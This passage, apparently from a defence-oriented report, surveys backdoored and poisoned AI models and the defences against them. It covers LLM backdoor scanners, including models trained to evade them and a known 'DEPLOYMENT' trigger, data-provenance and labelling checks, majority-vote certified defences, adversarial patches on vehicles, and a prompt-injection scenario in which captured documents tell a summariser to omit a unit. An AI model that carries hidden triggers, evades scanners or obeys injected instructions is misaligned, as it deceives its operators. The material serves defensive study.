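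These scores are good, but the contests favored the detectors in some ways. In the language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four leading detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models had shown only a small drop. An enemy could still benefit from a weak trigger, such as one that hid half of its missile launchers.

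Detectors that did well in one round often did poorly on models from another, even when both rounds tested image classifiers. Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same, like a painted patch. The evaluators also built a simulated wheeled robot that drove towards an obstacle when other moving objects flanked or tailed it, and a search for patches would miss that kind of trigger.

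Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with, because of flaws that TrojAI called "natural trojans". A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, for example that cows appear on grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. A military might want to know about such flaws even though nobody planted them.

Removing a backdoor was harder than detecting one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's success it eliminated by the share of ordinary performance the model kept. The best repairs scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, but the top score on language models was 0.52 in a late-2024 snapshot of the leaderboard. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

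They also call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them, which is surprising after the perfect scores. The likely explanation is that the contest's language models were small by current standards and their backdoors tied a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. One winning detector looked for such replies by trying each word in the model's vocabulary as an opening and checking whether the model completed a sentence with unusual certainty. That method would find much less evidence of a backdoor that makes a model slant its summaries whenever a certain subject comes up.

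### Scanning open-weight language models

Several researchers published new scanners in 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to corrupt them. The scanner feeds the model the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make it reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger. It then tests fragments of the output for signs of a trigger, such as the model ignoring the rest of the prompt or its replies becoming unusually predictable. The fragments don't need to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

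According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner was tested on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It flagged 36 of the 41 that had fixed-reply backdoors and none of the 13 clean ones. It was less reliable on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the harmful output varies. Microsoft had not tested it on models that handle images as well as text, and advises buyers to use it as one of several defences.

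Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method. Their weights still carried traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first overall. Any published scanner has this weakness, because an attacker can test a backdoor against the scanner before delivering the model.

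Some methods give an inspector a useful clue without finding the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest, and an analyst could start from those, though none of them set off the backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, considers a scanner that combines several techniques to be suitable for deciding which models need a closer look, but not for certifying a model as clean.

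### What an alarm would mean

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare tampering is. Suppose a military checks 200 models, 2 of which contain backdoors, with a detector that catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, it will catch 1.8 of the 2 tampered models and flag about 10 of the 198 clean ones, so about 2 of its 12 or so alarms will be real.

The military would then have to investigate all 12 models or give them up, and an investigation might be inconclusive if a clean model has a natural trojan. The scan would still be worthwhile, because each of the other 188 models would have only about a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1%. That figure assumes that the detector catches 90% of the backdoors an enemy would use, but an enemy has good reason to choose backdoors that it misses.

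Small tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in its test, but a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of the same result.

### Asking the vendor for a list of ingredients

If a buyer can't work out a model's history from its weights, it can ask the vendor to document it. In May 2023, Young Bang told companies that the Army was considering an AI bill of materials. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials* reports that Bang wanted to know what data a vendor had used and what it had tested, to reduce the risk of poisoned data and "Trojan triggers". The idea came from software bills of materials, which list a program's components so that users can check them for known weaknesses.

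Companies feared for their intellectual property, and Bang admitted that they had a point. Depending on what the Army asked for, the details that would help an inspector could also let a competitor reconstruct a vendor's algorithm.

The security firm Trail of Bits supported the Army's proposal but had a different objection, that a fixed list misses some of what happens during training. *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* describes the proposal as a list of software components, a description of the model and its training, and a record of where the data came from. These would not show, for example, whether an attacker had controlled the order in which the model saw its data, which can be a way to poison it.

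Trail of Bits recommended adding details of the labels, the labelling procedure and the security of the data pipeline to the list. It also wanted the Army to combine the list with integrity checks and searches for anomalous data, and called for a shared database of known weaknesses in AI models. It thought practical tools for tracing data automatically were still years away.

When the Army dropped the full list in spring 2024, it said it would ask for a short summary card instead. Bang compared it to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm" and, according to Breaking Defense, told reporters it would be less detailed and less threatening to companies. This made it easier for the Army to buy from them, but a buyer can learn very little from a few headline figures about whether someone has tampered with a model.

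*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, has since proposed a version of the longer list, a seven-part AI bill of materials to accompany every model that one armed service passes to another. It would describe the model, its data, how the developer trained it, any pre-trained parts and their origins, its software, the results of security tests, and the government's legal rights. The section on pre-trained parts would be especially useful to a military that builds on other people's base models, because if someone later discovered a backdoor in one of them, officials could quickly find every system that used it.

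Courtney would match the depth of checking to the risk. A chatbot for office work would go through automated checks in 72 hours, and an aid for intelligence analysts would get a 15-day review. Targeting systems would need a full safety case backed by test evidence. The proposal responds to pressure for speed. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release, but security approval routinely takes three to six months or longer.

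A bill of materials helps a buyer trace a known problem, but a dishonest vendor can leave things out, and an honest one may not know that its data is poisoned. Even a complete and truthful list of data and software would not expose the rigged random numbers in the stronger proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, because the company in that proof uses exactly the data and program it promised. The security tests in Courtney's list are more useful for detecting tampering, provided that someone other than the vendor runs them.

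### Which buyers gain from controlling the training

A military gains most if it trains a model from scratch and its own staff generate the random numbers and handle the weights. No outside trainer then has the access needed to plant an undetectable backdoor, though poisoned data and disloyal staff remain risks. Few projects can work this way. Even TrojAI's evaluators, who trained from scratch whenever they could, started from public pre-trained models for their object detectors and language models.

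A military that fine-tunes someone else's base model is protected mainly against tampering during fine-tuning. It can compare the model before and after that stage, and Reese and colleagues found tampering much easier to detect when an inspector had the original. But if the original already contains a backdoor, both versions may carry it and the comparison can miss it. The Army would be in this position under Bang's plan.

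A buyer could in principle get some of the benefit while leaving the training to a vendor. The buyer would supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the vendor had run the agreed program on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this option, but producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training. The buyer must also know which program to ask for, and many buyers hire a vendor because they lack that knowledge.

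A military that only rents access to a model is least able to detect tampering. It cannot use scanners that need the weights, and it has the same limited access as the weaker inspector in the theorem, from whom a vendor can hide a backdoor in any classifier.

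## How does a controlled pipeline keep poisoned data out?

Backdoors are hard to find in a finished model, so a military that runs its own training has good reason to look for poisoned data before training, when people can still inspect the pictures and labels. Suppose the Army's controlled environment receives a batch of 10,000 drone pictures for retraining its vehicle model. The Army's own drones took most of them, a contractor supplied the rest, and an outside firm labelled them all.

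The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2025), published the main official advice on protecting such data in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cyber defence agency CISA, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) followed in October with guidance on the wider AI supply chain, and revised it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the NSA. Its summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on quarantining and testing data and on testing a model's performance. The Australian agency also writes that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, though it names none.

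Neither document sets a fixed order of checks, but most of the advice fits somewhere on a batch's way from arrival to training.

### Source, hash and signature

Staff first establish who took each picture, when, where and with which sensor, and who has handled it since. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping outside data on an isolated system and scanning it with automated tools for malicious content and signs of poisoning before moving it to internal systems. These checks should catch an unknown supplier, or pictures whose claimed date and place don't match their contents. They will miss data poisoned by a hostile employee at a reputable supplier. The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data, but a supplier who doesn't know about the poison can sign it in good faith.

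Next, staff check that nobody has changed the files in transit. The supplier uses a program to compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters, from each picture file. The Army computes the hash again on arrival and compares the two. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

An attacker who can replace a picture in transit might also replace its hash, so the supplier adds a digital signature, which nobody can produce without the supplier's secret key. NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. They prefer signature methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

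Hashes work well against some of the cheapest attacks. If the publisher of a web dataset had listed a hash beside each address, the lapsed-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 would fail, because the new owner's pictures would not match the hashes. But as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, a hash does not reveal changes made before the source published the file.

The protection a signature gives therefore depends on who signs and when. If the drone signs each frame as it records it, an attacker has to compromise the drone or its key. A contractor's signature on the whole collection at delivery is just as valid, but it also covers any changes the contractor's staff made to the pictures beforehand.

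### Storage and access

Once the pictures are inside, the Army has to keep people from altering them. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only record, where users can add entries but cannot remove or rewrite them without being noticed. If an engineer crops or flips a picture to create more training examples, the new version gets its own entry, with a note of the change. The training program checks the database's certificate before every run. If the check fails, the operators should abort the training and audit the whole database.

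Access limits reduce the number of people who could poison the data. In its guide to AI cybersecurity, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends restricting who can enter a training system and what each user can do there, and keeping audit records. A labeller, for instance, could be allowed to add labels but not to alter pictures or delete a colleague's work. The department also mentions cutting the training environment off from other networks as an option. The specific measures aren't mandatory, since the department's organisations choose those that suit each system.

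These controls are good at keeping outsiders away from the data and showing who changed what. They don't prevent a labeller from entering a false label, because labellers are authorised to enter labels.

### A second pair of eyes on the labels

Double labelling is a more direct check on tampering. A second person labels some or all of the pictures without seeing the first person's answers, and a supervisor reviews any disagreements. Labelling every picture twice would double the cost, but even a small random sample is effective against large-scale tampering.

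Suppose the second labeller checks 500 of the 10,000 pictures. If a hostile labeller has falsified 250 labels, the sample will contain 12 or 13 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about two in a million. With 50 false labels, the chance of missing them all is about 8%, and with only 10 it rises to 60%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that something is wrong, but not to find every false label. After finding a few, the Army would have to recheck all of the hostile labeller's work.

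Honest labellers also disagree, especially about blurred overhead images, so a single mismatch proves little. Supervisors would look for patterns, such as disagreements that cluster around one labeller, one type of vehicle or one visual mark. In the *BadNets* experiment, researchers labelled stop signs bearing stickers as speed-limit signs. A second labeller would have seen ordinary stop signs and labelled them that way.

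The second labeller has to be independent of the first. Two employees of the same infiltrated firm, or two people following the same bad instructions, might give the same wrong label. Double labelling also doesn't catch poisoned data whose labels are all correct, as in the *Mirage* attack on laser-scan detectors.

### Searching for outliers

A program can look for pictures that don't resemble others with the same label. It reduces each picture to a list of numbers describing its visual features, then compares those numbers. A missile launcher labelled as a farm vehicle will probably stand out because it looks more like other launchers than like tractors. The NSA and its partners advise running such searches before training, and cleaning the data again before every later round of training or fine-tuning.

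An attacker can try to make poisoned pictures blend in, and they may stop being unusual if there are enough of them, so a filter that looks for outliers could miss them. Such a filter can also reject good data. This is a particular problem for a military, because the first pictures of snow, repainted lorries or a new enemy vehicle are outliers too. Deleting every outlier automatically would remove the examples the model needs to cope with drift. It is safer to have the filter flag pictures and let a person decide, though that takes analysts' time.

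The NSA and its partners describe filtering malicious data out of web-scale collections as an active area of research and a best-effort task for which they can't yet prescribe exact methods. The Army was still looking for tools in September 2025. *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition* (Hepburn, 2025) reports that it picked six winners that month in a contest, run with Project Linchpin and with a $2 million prize pool, for software that checks and prepares data automatically. The announcement gives no figures for how much poisoned data any of the entries can catch.

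In their 2025 advice, the NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are only a few, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this does little against a simple backdoor, although it may still weaken poison that gives a model a general bias.

### Trial training

As a last check before the batch goes into regular use, engineers train two copies of the vehicle model, one with the new batch and one without, keeping everything else the same. They then run both on a trusted test set that neither the contractor nor the labelling firm has ever handled. If the copy trained on the batch misses missile launchers that the other copy finds, the engineers know to inspect the batch.

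Trial training is good at catching broad damage and honest mistakes but poor at catching a backdoor, because the test set won't contain the trigger unless the engineers happen to guess it. The test set also needs protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned the test set.

The NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual changes in performance after deployment usually mean drift and abrupt ones more likely mean poisoning. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker can poison the data slowly, and a dormant backdoor doesn't change performance at all.

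### A guarantee by majority vote

All the checks so far depend on a person or program recognising the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to limit its effect without recognising it. The trainers split the data into separate shards, say 50, and train one model on each. To classify a new picture, they run all 50 models and take the most common answer. Each training example is in only one shard, so an attacker who inserts or removes one example can affect only one of the 50 answers.

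Suppose 34 models classify a vehicle as a tank and 16 as a lorry. At worst, one poisoned example turns one tank vote into a lorry vote, which narrows the gap of 18 votes by 2. Nine poisoned examples could bring the count to 25 against 25. If ties go to "tank", the answer survives, so the guarantee covers up to 9 inserted or removed examples. If ties go to "lorry", it covers only 8, which would leave the count at 26 to 24. With two candidate answers, the general rule is

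$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner, $n_2$ the number for the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Replacing or relabelling an existing picture counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different shard. A guarantee against 9 changes therefore covers only 4 altered pictures. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models can't guarantee against more than 25 changes. Within those limits, the guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designed the examples. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

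Levine and Feizi also developed a version for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. A program first learns from all the pictures without using their labels. Every model shares what the program learned, then uses only the labels in its own shard. They tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of changes after which at least half the test pictures would still get the correct answer.

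| Pictures | What the attacker can change | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed changes for half the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures and labels | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures and labels | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Pictures and labels | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
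| Traffic signs | Pictures and labels | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 95.80% | 176 |

The guarantees are much stronger when an attacker can change only the labels. That case fits the Army's situation fairly well, because an army that collects its own footage but pays an outside firm to label it has more reason to trust the pictures than the labels. If the attacker can also insert pictures, the guarantees are weak, and using more models can weaken them further because each model then learns from too little data to be reliable.

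### What the vote costs

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested the original method on a harder problem, with 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A single model trained on everything was right 52.53% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with 3 shards and 18.29% with 16. It fell much less on an easier version of the task, in which the correct category only had to be among the model's top 100, from 97.03% with one model to 83.17% with 16. A model that distinguishes a dozen types of vehicle might lose less accuracy too, but only if the Army had plenty of pictures of each type.

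The extra computing comes mainly when the models are used. Wang and Feizi gave each model in the group a narrower network, and total training time fell from 5.3 hours for the single model to 2.9 hours for 16. But classifying 50,000 pictures took about 119 seconds instead of 15 in one setting. A data centre could easily handle the extra work, but a small drone running the models on its own battery might not.

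In practice, the method can help somewhat beyond its guarantee. With 16 models, the guarantee could never cover more than 8 poisoned examples. When Wang and Feizi planted 32 pictures with a large black patch, the backdoor worked 70% of the time against the single model but 23% of the time against the 16. With 384 such pictures, the method barely helped, as the rates were 98% and 97%.

Later work has improved these guarantees, for example by letting the models' training sets overlap in a planned way, as Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) did in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. For a task that takes 1,000 examples, a set of 50,000 could tolerate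 on the order of 50. If the conjecture is correct and the models learn efficiently, splitting and voting is already close to the best possible defence of this kind.

### Why a buyer cannot do this

The guarantee holds only if the trainers assign each example to a shard by a fixed rule based only on the example itself, so that adding one picture doesn't move others to different shards. They must also sort the data within each shard and use the same random numbers each time, so that the same data always produces the same model.

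One of the clearest technical advantages of running the training is the ability to produce 50 models that are known to be independent. A buyer who receives a finished model has a single set of weights trained on all the data, and can't divide it into 50 independent models afterwards. A vendor could deliver 50 models and promise that it had trained them separately, but the buyer would have to trust the vendor or obtain the data and repeat the training.

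Fine-tuning keeps only part of that advantage. If the Army fine-tuned 50 copies of the same downloaded base model, each poisoned example in the Army's own data would still affect only one copy, but poison in the base model could affect all 50 votes. The guarantee also applies only to models that choose a label. A vehicle detector must first find the objects in the frame, and Levine and Feizi did not work out how to vote on that.

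### How much protection each model needs

The Army's AI Layered Defense Framework matches protection to the harm that a compromised system could do. Fifty models, second labellers and audited databases would be excessive for software that sorts office mail. In *The Calculus of Caution*, Swanson (2024) compares this to choosing locks, where an expensive lock is justified for a bank's vault but would waste money on a child's piggy bank. Swanson argues that a programme should use the fewest protections that bring the risk down to a reasonable level, because each one adds cost and delay.

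The framework has three layers. Layer 1 is for widely useful tools that could do little harm if compromised, and its basic protections apply to every AI system. Layer 2 is for software of strategic value to a smaller group of users, and adds measures against the main risks. Layer 3 is for models that the Army cannot allow to be compromised, and calls for the best defences available. Swanson's example of a demanding case was a drone that must navigate, identify targets and decide when to engage while the enemy jams its communications. The model that finds vehicles for such a drone would surely belong in Layer 3.

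In an earlier plan that the Army outlined in May 2024, weapons and tactical systems would get protections tailored to each use, and business systems would get reusable ones, according to Breaking Defense's *DefendAI*. Systems that were isolated or faced only internal users might need only the light protections already built into Project Linchpin. So the Army did not consider the standard protections of its own controlled environment enough for a weapon.

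Programme managers would use the framework to assess their own systems. This is quick, but it lets a manager with a tight budget and a deadline decide how much security the project needs. Sorting by system also causes problems when programmes share data, which was one of Linchpin's main aims. If the Army collected pictures for a training simulator, and another team later used them for targeting, a Layer 3 model would be trained on data that had passed only the lighter Layer 1 checks. The checks on a dataset would have to match its most dangerous use, or someone would have to check the data again before each new use.

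In December 2024 Swanson said that the framework was still being built and that the Army wanted ways to detect and remove "Trojaned" data from large public datasets. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence law, gave the Department of Defense 180 days from 18 December 2025 to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The section lists model tampering and supply chain attacks among the threats to cover, but does not mention data poisoning by name. According to *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), a briefing by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Section 1513 requires security standards in proportion to risk, covering both data poisoning and insiders.

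### Authentic pictures of staged scenes

Nothing described so far would stop an enemy from deceiving the camera. Suppose the enemy parks a row of wooden tanks in a field. The Army's own drone photographs them, signs the frames and sends them home over a secure link. The source is genuine, the hash matches and the signature is valid. Two careful labellers agree that the pictures show tanks. If the Army trains a model on these pictures, it teaches the model to treat wooden decoys as tanks. The enemy could also make military convoys look and behave like civilian traffic until the Army's analysts label them that way.

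Content credentials are signed data attached to a picture to show its origin and any edits. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that credentials alone can't establish whether what a picture shows is "true". Their guidance doesn't discuss battlefield decoys, but the same limit applies to pictures of them. This is a serious problem for a military because the enemy controls much of what the military's drones film.

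Deep Partition Aggregation offers little protection here if it treats every frame as a separate example. One pass over the field could produce hundreds of frames, which the sorting rule would scatter across all 50 shards. The Army could assign whole flights to shards so one deceptive flight would affect only one model, but each model would train on less varied data. Wang and Feizi mention a related method, Temporal Aggregation, which trains each model on data from a different period. Its guarantee covers attacks that start too late or do not last long enough, so an enemy would have to keep up the deception for longer.

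The most obvious reply is to compare the pictures with other kinds of evidence. The NSA and its partners list cross-verification and source analysis among the ways to keep inaccurate information out of training data. A thermal camera might show that a supposed tank has no warm engine, though a real tank parked all night could look equally cold. Radar, intercepted radio signals or a second visit a week later might settle the question. Additional sources help only if the same decoy is unlikely to fool them all. For web data, the same guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear on many different sites, but footage of one wooden tank from three drones would contain the same error each time.

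Cross-checking makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out, because an enemy can improve its decoys to fool a second sensor. The Army may also have no thermal or radar data to check most of its pictures against. It could reserve the full checks for footage from areas the enemy controls, and rely more on scenes where it knows what is present, such as exercises with its own vehicles or trials with captured ones. Analysts who recognise a decoy don't necessarily have to discard the pictures, which become useful training examples when labelled "decoy".

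Some deception will get through and come to light only months later, perhaps when troops reach the field and find the wooden tanks. With good provenance records, the Army can then look up every frame taken of that field, find every model trained on those frames, and check what else the same unit staged. It will then have to retrain those models, because deleting the pictures will not remove what the models have already learned.

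## How does a controlled pipeline protect models against adversarial inputs?

An enemy can fool a finished model without touching its training data. Even a model trained on flawless data can fail on pictures unlike the ones it has seen. There are far more possible pictures than any army could collect, and an enemy who searches them can usually find one where a tank is obvious to a person but the model misses it. Cleaning the training data doesn't remove these weaknesses, because they don't come from tampering.

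An enemy on a battlefield usually can't edit the drone's video, so it has to put a pattern on a real vehicle. That pattern must still work when a moving drone films it from an unknown height, through dust or glare.

### Patterns on real vehicles

Such patterns work very well when researchers paste them into images digitally. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted one onto car roofs in aerial images and cut a detector's score from 56.2% to 6.0%. The score combines how many cars the detector found with how many of its detections were right. A random pattern cut the score to 20.0%, so part of the effect came from covering the roof.

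Printed patterns are less reliable. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues fixed printed sheets to three real cars and filmed them from above. On a side street, roof patterns reduced the detector's confidence that it was seeing a car to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. In a car park, the figure ranged from 21% to 75%. Patterns laid on the ground around the car worked better than roof patterns in computer tests, but worse once printed. A drop in confidence doesn't always mean the detector misses the car, because that depends on the operator's cut-off.

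A team led by the RAND Corporation had much less success in the California desert. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a drone follow a Jeep and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). In digital tests, their larger pattern cut the best detector's score from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it unchanged. When they printed patterns up to four feet square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

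Close-up phone pictures of the prints did produce false detections, so the prints themselves were not the problem. Scale is a more likely explanation, because shrinking a pattern by about a tenth removed its effect in a further computer test. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial inputs may be overstated.

Their test put the attacker at a disadvantage, though. They had little computing power, and they made all but one of the patterns without the random changes in size that help a pattern work at different distances. They also flew higher than the cameras in the test by Du and colleagues, which Woo and Lee put at about 40 and 60 metres. Together, the two tests suggest that a printed pattern can work against a low-flying drone when the attacker knows the model well, but that the effect is fragile.

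An enemy could also paint the whole vehicle. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that paint schemes designed without regard to practicality are highly effective, while practical ones are less so. Changing the vehicle's shape as well as applying a practical scheme made up the difference. Black and white stripes can also make a robot or driverless vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

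Ordinary disguise may be a greater danger than adversarial patterns. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied shore cameras used to detect uncrewed attack boats. In computer tests, patterns on the hull hid a boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have come closer to making hostile boats look harmless by using fishing boats and putting dummies on board. This kind of disguise requires no knowledge of the model and can also fool a human lookout.

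### Hostile text

A language model has a similar weakness. Suppose the Army uses one to summarise captured documents. The Army's instructions and the enemy's documents both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably separate the two. An enemy who expects the Army to capture a document could insert an instruction, such as to leave a certain unit out of the summary. The document would be authentic, and the attack could work even if the model's training data were clean, because developers train these models to follow written instructions.

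Hostile text is in some ways harder to defend against than a painted pattern, because it reaches the model exactly as the enemy wrote it, while printing, distance and weather can degrade a pattern. The enemy can also phrase the same instruction in countless ways, so many versions may still work on a model trained to ignore known examples. It is safer to limit the damage, for instance by preventing the model from sending messages or changing files on its own and having an analyst check important summaries against the originals.

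### Training on the worst case

For image models, the best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures. In mathematical terms, they look for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the model's answer after someone adds a change $\delta$ to the picture. The loss $L$ measures how wrong that answer is, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the engineers allow.

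The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each picture, the training program searches for the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that altered picture. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means that training aims for a low average error over all the pictures. The search is approximate, and repeating it throughout training adds a lot of computing.

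*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models that have such defences with ordinary models. The table covers the three tests in which an attacker may change every pixel slightly, by either 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures, in percentage points, for defended models compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

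| Test pictures | Permitted change per pixel | Defended models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones, but the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, one classifier listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scored 79.1% on unaltered pictures and 53.1% on attacked ones.

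Adversarial training would make a military's model less accurate on ordinary pictures every day and would help only when an enemy attacked. Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong. On the ImageNet averages, adversarial training would gain about 47 correct answers per 100 attacked pictures and lose 8.5 per 100 ordinary ones. It would give more correct answers overall only if the enemy had altered more than about 15% of the pictures. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes on attacked pictures may matter more, because an enemy would put its patterns on the vehicles it most wanted to hide.

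The size of the change permitted to each pixel also matters a great deal. A change of 8 steps out of 255 is about 3% of the range from black to white, which people can barely see. A painted pattern changes fewer pixels but changes them much more, so these benchmark scores don't measure protection against painted patterns. Engineers can train a vehicle model on pictures with bold patterns on roofs and beside vehicles, as Woo and Lee recommend, but they would have to guess what kinds of pattern the enemy will use.

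### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Adversarial training offers no proof that a cleverer attacker won't find a more damaging change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described a method that comes with a proof. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Because of the noise, a small change by an attacker can shift the vote only slightly. This resembles the majority vote that protects against poisoned data, except that one model votes on many noisy pictures.

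The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, on a scale that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The model gives the winning answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two distances are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

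To find the size of a change, the operator squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1, about three times the guaranteed limit. Even with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the limit would be only 0.77.

A painted patch changes the image much more. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels in the drone's picture and changes each by half the range from black to white, the total change is 10. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 vote, the operator would need noise of about 7.8 to guarantee the answer against that change. That is nearly eight times the whole range from black to white and would make the picture unrecognisable. The guarantee is therefore useful against faint changes to a digital image, but it does not cover a painted patch.

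Other methods guarantee that no change within a patch of limited size can alter a classifier's answer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report that advised the US Air Force on testing AI, says that earlier versions made models slower and less accurate and that newer designs reduced both problems. It calls this research promising but warns that robustness guarantees had generally applied only in restrictive cases.

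### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Department of Defense's advanced research agency, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to find defences that work against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* says existing defences work only against particular attacks, and criticises tests that rely on simple measures with little relevance to security.

The programme's published results are mainly tools for other researchers. They include Armory, a virtual platform for testing defences; APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work in the real world; and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Hartnett and colleagues used to make their desert patterns. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. He offered no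 figures for how well the defences worked, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The department requested no money for GARD in fiscal 2025, because the programme was ending.

Its work left open whether these attacks would succeed in battle. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. In March 2025, the agency launched a two-year programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to test AI in more realistic conditions. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, had earlier helped the Army plan security tests for Linchpin.

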